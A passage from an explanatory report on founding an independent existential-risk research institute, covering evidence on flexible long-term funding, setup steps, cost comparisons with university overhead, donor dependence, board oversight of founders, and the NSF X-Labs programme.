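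Perimeter has its own board but shares some of its researchers with the University of Waterloo. The astrophysicist Avery Broderick, for example, splits his time equally between the two. The university also awards degrees to students who train at Perimeter.

An existential-risk institute could copy Santa Fe's use of external professors fairly easily. Public funding like Perimeter's would be harder to get, because theoretical physics was already a respected subject that a minister could support without much explanation.

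### What long, flexible funding did for biologists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) gives better evidence on whether freedom leads to more original work. It compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, typically appoints a scientist for five years, allows changes of direction, and is lenient at the first review. It funds anyone it drops for two more years. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health usually lasts about three years and pays for a specified project, and a scientist whose project fails may struggle to renew the grant.

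The sample included 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed government grants to keep their labs going. Because the HHMI scientists had stronger records to begin with, the researchers estimated each person's chance of being appointed, based on earlier successes and other characteristics, and dropped 49 people who had no good match. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed.

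Appointment as a Howard Hughes scientist raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the top 5% most cited by 55%, and it nearly doubled the number in the top 1%. The scientists also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier one. This suggests that they were taking bigger risks and not just benefiting from a famous name. The topics of their papers also changed more.

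The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and the gains appeared only after four or five. A funder who reviewed the program after three years could have concluded that it made no difference. FHI's two- and three-year contracts would have ended before any similar benefit appeared.

The results carry over to existential-risk research only in part:

- **Money:** Howard Hughes gave generous budgets as well as freedom, and its scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar.
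- **Selection:** The panel may have recognized people who were about to try something new anyway. Statistical matching can't rule this out.
- **Experience:** Everyone appointed had tenure or was on track for it. The study says little about a recent graduate with strange ideas and no record.
- **Feedback:** A biologist's failed experiment shows that an idea was wrong. Someone who estimates the chance of human extinction could be wrong for ten years without finding out.

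Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also stay at their universities, so the study is evidence for a type of funding, not for independence. A donor could offer the same terms to a university center. Independence helps if the university would stop the center from using the money flexibly.

### What to set up in the first year

A new institute has to arrange the services a host university's central offices would normally provide. The table gives a realistic order for a small English charity, though delays at a bank or regulator could easily add a few months.

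| When | What to do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months 1–3 | Recruit at least three trustees, including someone who can read accounts, and apply to register as a charity | The board controls the money and can dismiss the director |
| Months 1–3 | Ask an existing charity to act as fiscal sponsor | It can receive gifts while the application is under review |
| Months 3–5 | Open a bank account, set up payroll and pensions, and buy employer's insurance | The institute needs these before it employs anyone |
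| Months 4–6 | Apply for a licence to sponsor visas | Many foreign researchers can't start without one |
| Months 4–8 | Arrange visiting posts at a university for two or three researchers | These can provide journal access and seminars, though publishers' licences don't always cover visitors |
| Before any survey or experiment on people | Arrange ethics review through a partner university or a paid committee | Many journals won't publish such research without it |
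| By month 12 | Appoint an auditor, even if the law doesn't yet require one | UKRI wants three years of audited accounts from new organizations that apply directly |

An institute whose researchers mostly write philosophy can postpone the ethics review. One that studies how people react to AI systems can't.

Some institutes need much less than others. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in the United States in 2011, has kept a small, dispersed staff and used another charity as its fiscal sponsor, so it hasn't needed a large office or full financial systems of its own. Forethought, a small nonprofit in Oxford, took its present form in 2025, the year GPI closed. William MacAskill and his colleagues there study how society should prepare for very powerful AI, so their main cost is presumably salaries.

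LawZero, in Montreal, costs more to run because it needs engineers and computing power to build AI systems. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers and stayed a professor at the Université de Montréal, so he kept most of the prestige of a university affiliation. An unknown founder would probably raise less.

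### The same team inside and outside a university

Suppose a director and six researchers want to compare the cost of a university center with that of an independent institute. The director costs £120,000 a year and each researcher £75,000, as in the earlier example of five permanent posts. The other figures are rough assumptions. The center needs one administrator, while the institute also needs a head of operations.

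| First-year cost | University, 15% overhead | University, 40% overhead | Independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director and six researchers | £570,000 | £570,000 | £570,000 |
| Operations staff | £60,000 | £60,000 | £140,000 |
| Travel, events, visas and recruitment | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| University overhead | £103,500 | £276,000 | None |
| Office for nine people | In overhead | In overhead | £54,000 |
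| Payroll, accounts and audit | In overhead | In overhead | £25,000 |
| Insurance and legal advice | In overhead | In overhead | £20,000 |
| IT, journals and ethics review | In overhead | In overhead | £21,000 |
| One-time set-up costs | None | None | £30,000 |
| **Total** | **£793,500** | **£966,000** | **£920,000** |

The independent institute is cheaper in its first year only if the university would charge more than about 33% in overhead. After that the threshold falls to 29%, because the set-up costs don't recur. Many donors negotiate a lower rate than this, so a founder who leaves a university just to avoid overhead may pay more.

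Independence also becomes relatively cheaper as an institute grows, because an audit for twenty people costs little more than an audit for seven. A group of two or three researchers would probably spend too much of its money on administration, so it should consider using a fiscal sponsor for the long term.

The table leaves out reserves, which an independent charity needs in case a grant is late. Keeping six months of normal spending in the bank would take another £445,000, so the founder needs to raise almost £1.4 million to secure the first year. The table is also based on equal pay. A 20% rise for the director and researchers would add £114,000 a year.

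### When one donor changes course

The Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford has far more money than any existential-risk center, but it depends on one man, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison. He was expected to spend £10 billion on it over a decade. The institute is a for-profit company, according to the University of Oxford's *UNLOCK EVOLUTION…* (2026), so it has no charity trustees who must protect a charitable purpose.

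Its president, the Oxford medical scientist John Bell, left in September 2025 after clashing with Ellison and the institute's chief operating officer over what he saw as a "downgraded vision". That November, Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reported that only £2 billion of the £10 billion had been committed. Ellison had tightened his control and cut the institute's 10 to 20 projects to a handful, in AI and robotics, DNA sequencing, biology and plant science. A former employee called the change "a bait and switch". The cuts included work on pandemic preparedness, the part of the institute's research closest to existential risk.

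Ellison stayed involved in Oxford. In October 2025, a month before that report, he agreed to put a further £890 million into the campus, which is to have space for up to 7,000 employees, according to Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* (2025). The institute opened its first major laboratory in January 2026. It still funds Oxford doctoral students and expected a second group in autumn 2026, according to the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Introducing the 2026 Graduate Ellison Scholars* (2026).

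The change of plan mattered more to the pandemic researchers than the total budget. A donor who owns an institute can change what it studies without breaking any agreement. The university was in a stronger position than the institute's own staff because it had a separate partnership. Cherwell reports that the university was still receiving £20 million a year, plus a one-time £30 million for scholarships.

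An existential-risk charity has more legal protection than the Ellison Institute because the charity's trustees must follow its stated purposes. But they can't make a donor renew a grant. A founder should ask the main donor for several years of funding in advance and name the most important research subjects in the grant agreement. Having 300 donors, as the Santa Fe Institute does, would be safer still, but finding that many takes years, and most will give small amounts.

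### Founder control and outside checks

At a university, a hiring panel can reject a director's favorite candidate, and the finance office can question an expense. In a new nonprofit, the founder often chooses the trustees, hires the staff and knows the donors personally. Everyone may also share the founder's view of which risks matter most. This lets the institute act quickly, but it may also pursue a bad idea for years because nobody has both the knowledge and the authority to stop it.

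A board's power to dismiss the director may be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A research institute would have far less money at stake, but its staff and donors could also be more loyal to the founder than to the trustees.

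Trustees can reduce this risk by serving fixed terms and making sure that the founder, employees and donors together never hold a majority of seats. They should also get independent advice on the research. Howard Hughes is a good model because it combined freedom with a demanding review. After five years, each scientist submitted only five papers and defended their work before leading researchers from outside the program. An existential-risk institute could pay four outsiders £2,500 each to review its work in the same way, for a total of £10,000, or about 1% of the sample budget. At least one of them should be someone who doubts that the field is worthwhile.

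Doctoral students would provide another check, since a thesis has to satisfy examiners, but a university would have to agree to enroll them. Junior researchers at an independent institute may also get less teaching experience, which could hurt them if they later apply for academic jobs.

### Public money for teams outside universities

Governments have started to fund independent research groups more deliberately. In August 2025 Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed that the US government fund 25 "X-Labs". Each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. That December the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for comments on a similar program called Tech Labs. NSF launched the program in May 2026 with up to $1.5 billion over ten years, and adopted Watney's term "X-Labs" as its name.

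NSF's rules for the program address the kinds of problems FHI complained about. To qualify for full funding, a team must be able to hire, set salaries, spend money and change its research direction without a parent institution's approval. The team can't share its board with a parent institution, and it should make decisions "in days not weeks" (NSF).

Teams first receive up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of 9 to 12 months. Those that pass a review can then get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with possible renewal. The total budget averages $150 million a year, enough for only three teams at the maximum rate.

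On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to give preparatory awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. Universities can host teams during the program's first phase, and one of the seven is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NSF has announced four other topics: quantum systems, AI for physical systems, the functions of genetic sequences, and the physical limits of computing. In July, when proposals on quantum systems were almost due, NSF had not yet written the criteria for the second phase, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

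Some researchers may need their university's permission to apply for NSF funding meant to let them work independently of it. The University of Colorado Boulder held an internal competition for would-be applicants, with a deadline of 9 November, three months before NSF's deadline (CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*).

Most existential-risk research doesn't fit NSF's X-Labs. NSF wants new technologies that other scientists and companies can build on, and it excludes projects whose only obstacles are non-technical. A team developing a sensor that detects unknown pathogens might have a chance, but one studying the ethics of extinction or the regulation of AI companies would not. The work must also take place in the United States.

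X-Labs gives researchers a different kind of freedom than Howard Hughes does. A team controls its own hiring and spending, but NSF pays only after the team reaches agreed milestones. The first major review comes within a year, whereas the Howard Hughes scientists took four or five years to outperform their peers. Milestones suit a team building a microscope, because reviewers can check whether it works. A team that doesn't yet know which question to ask will probably need a private donor who is willing to wait for results.
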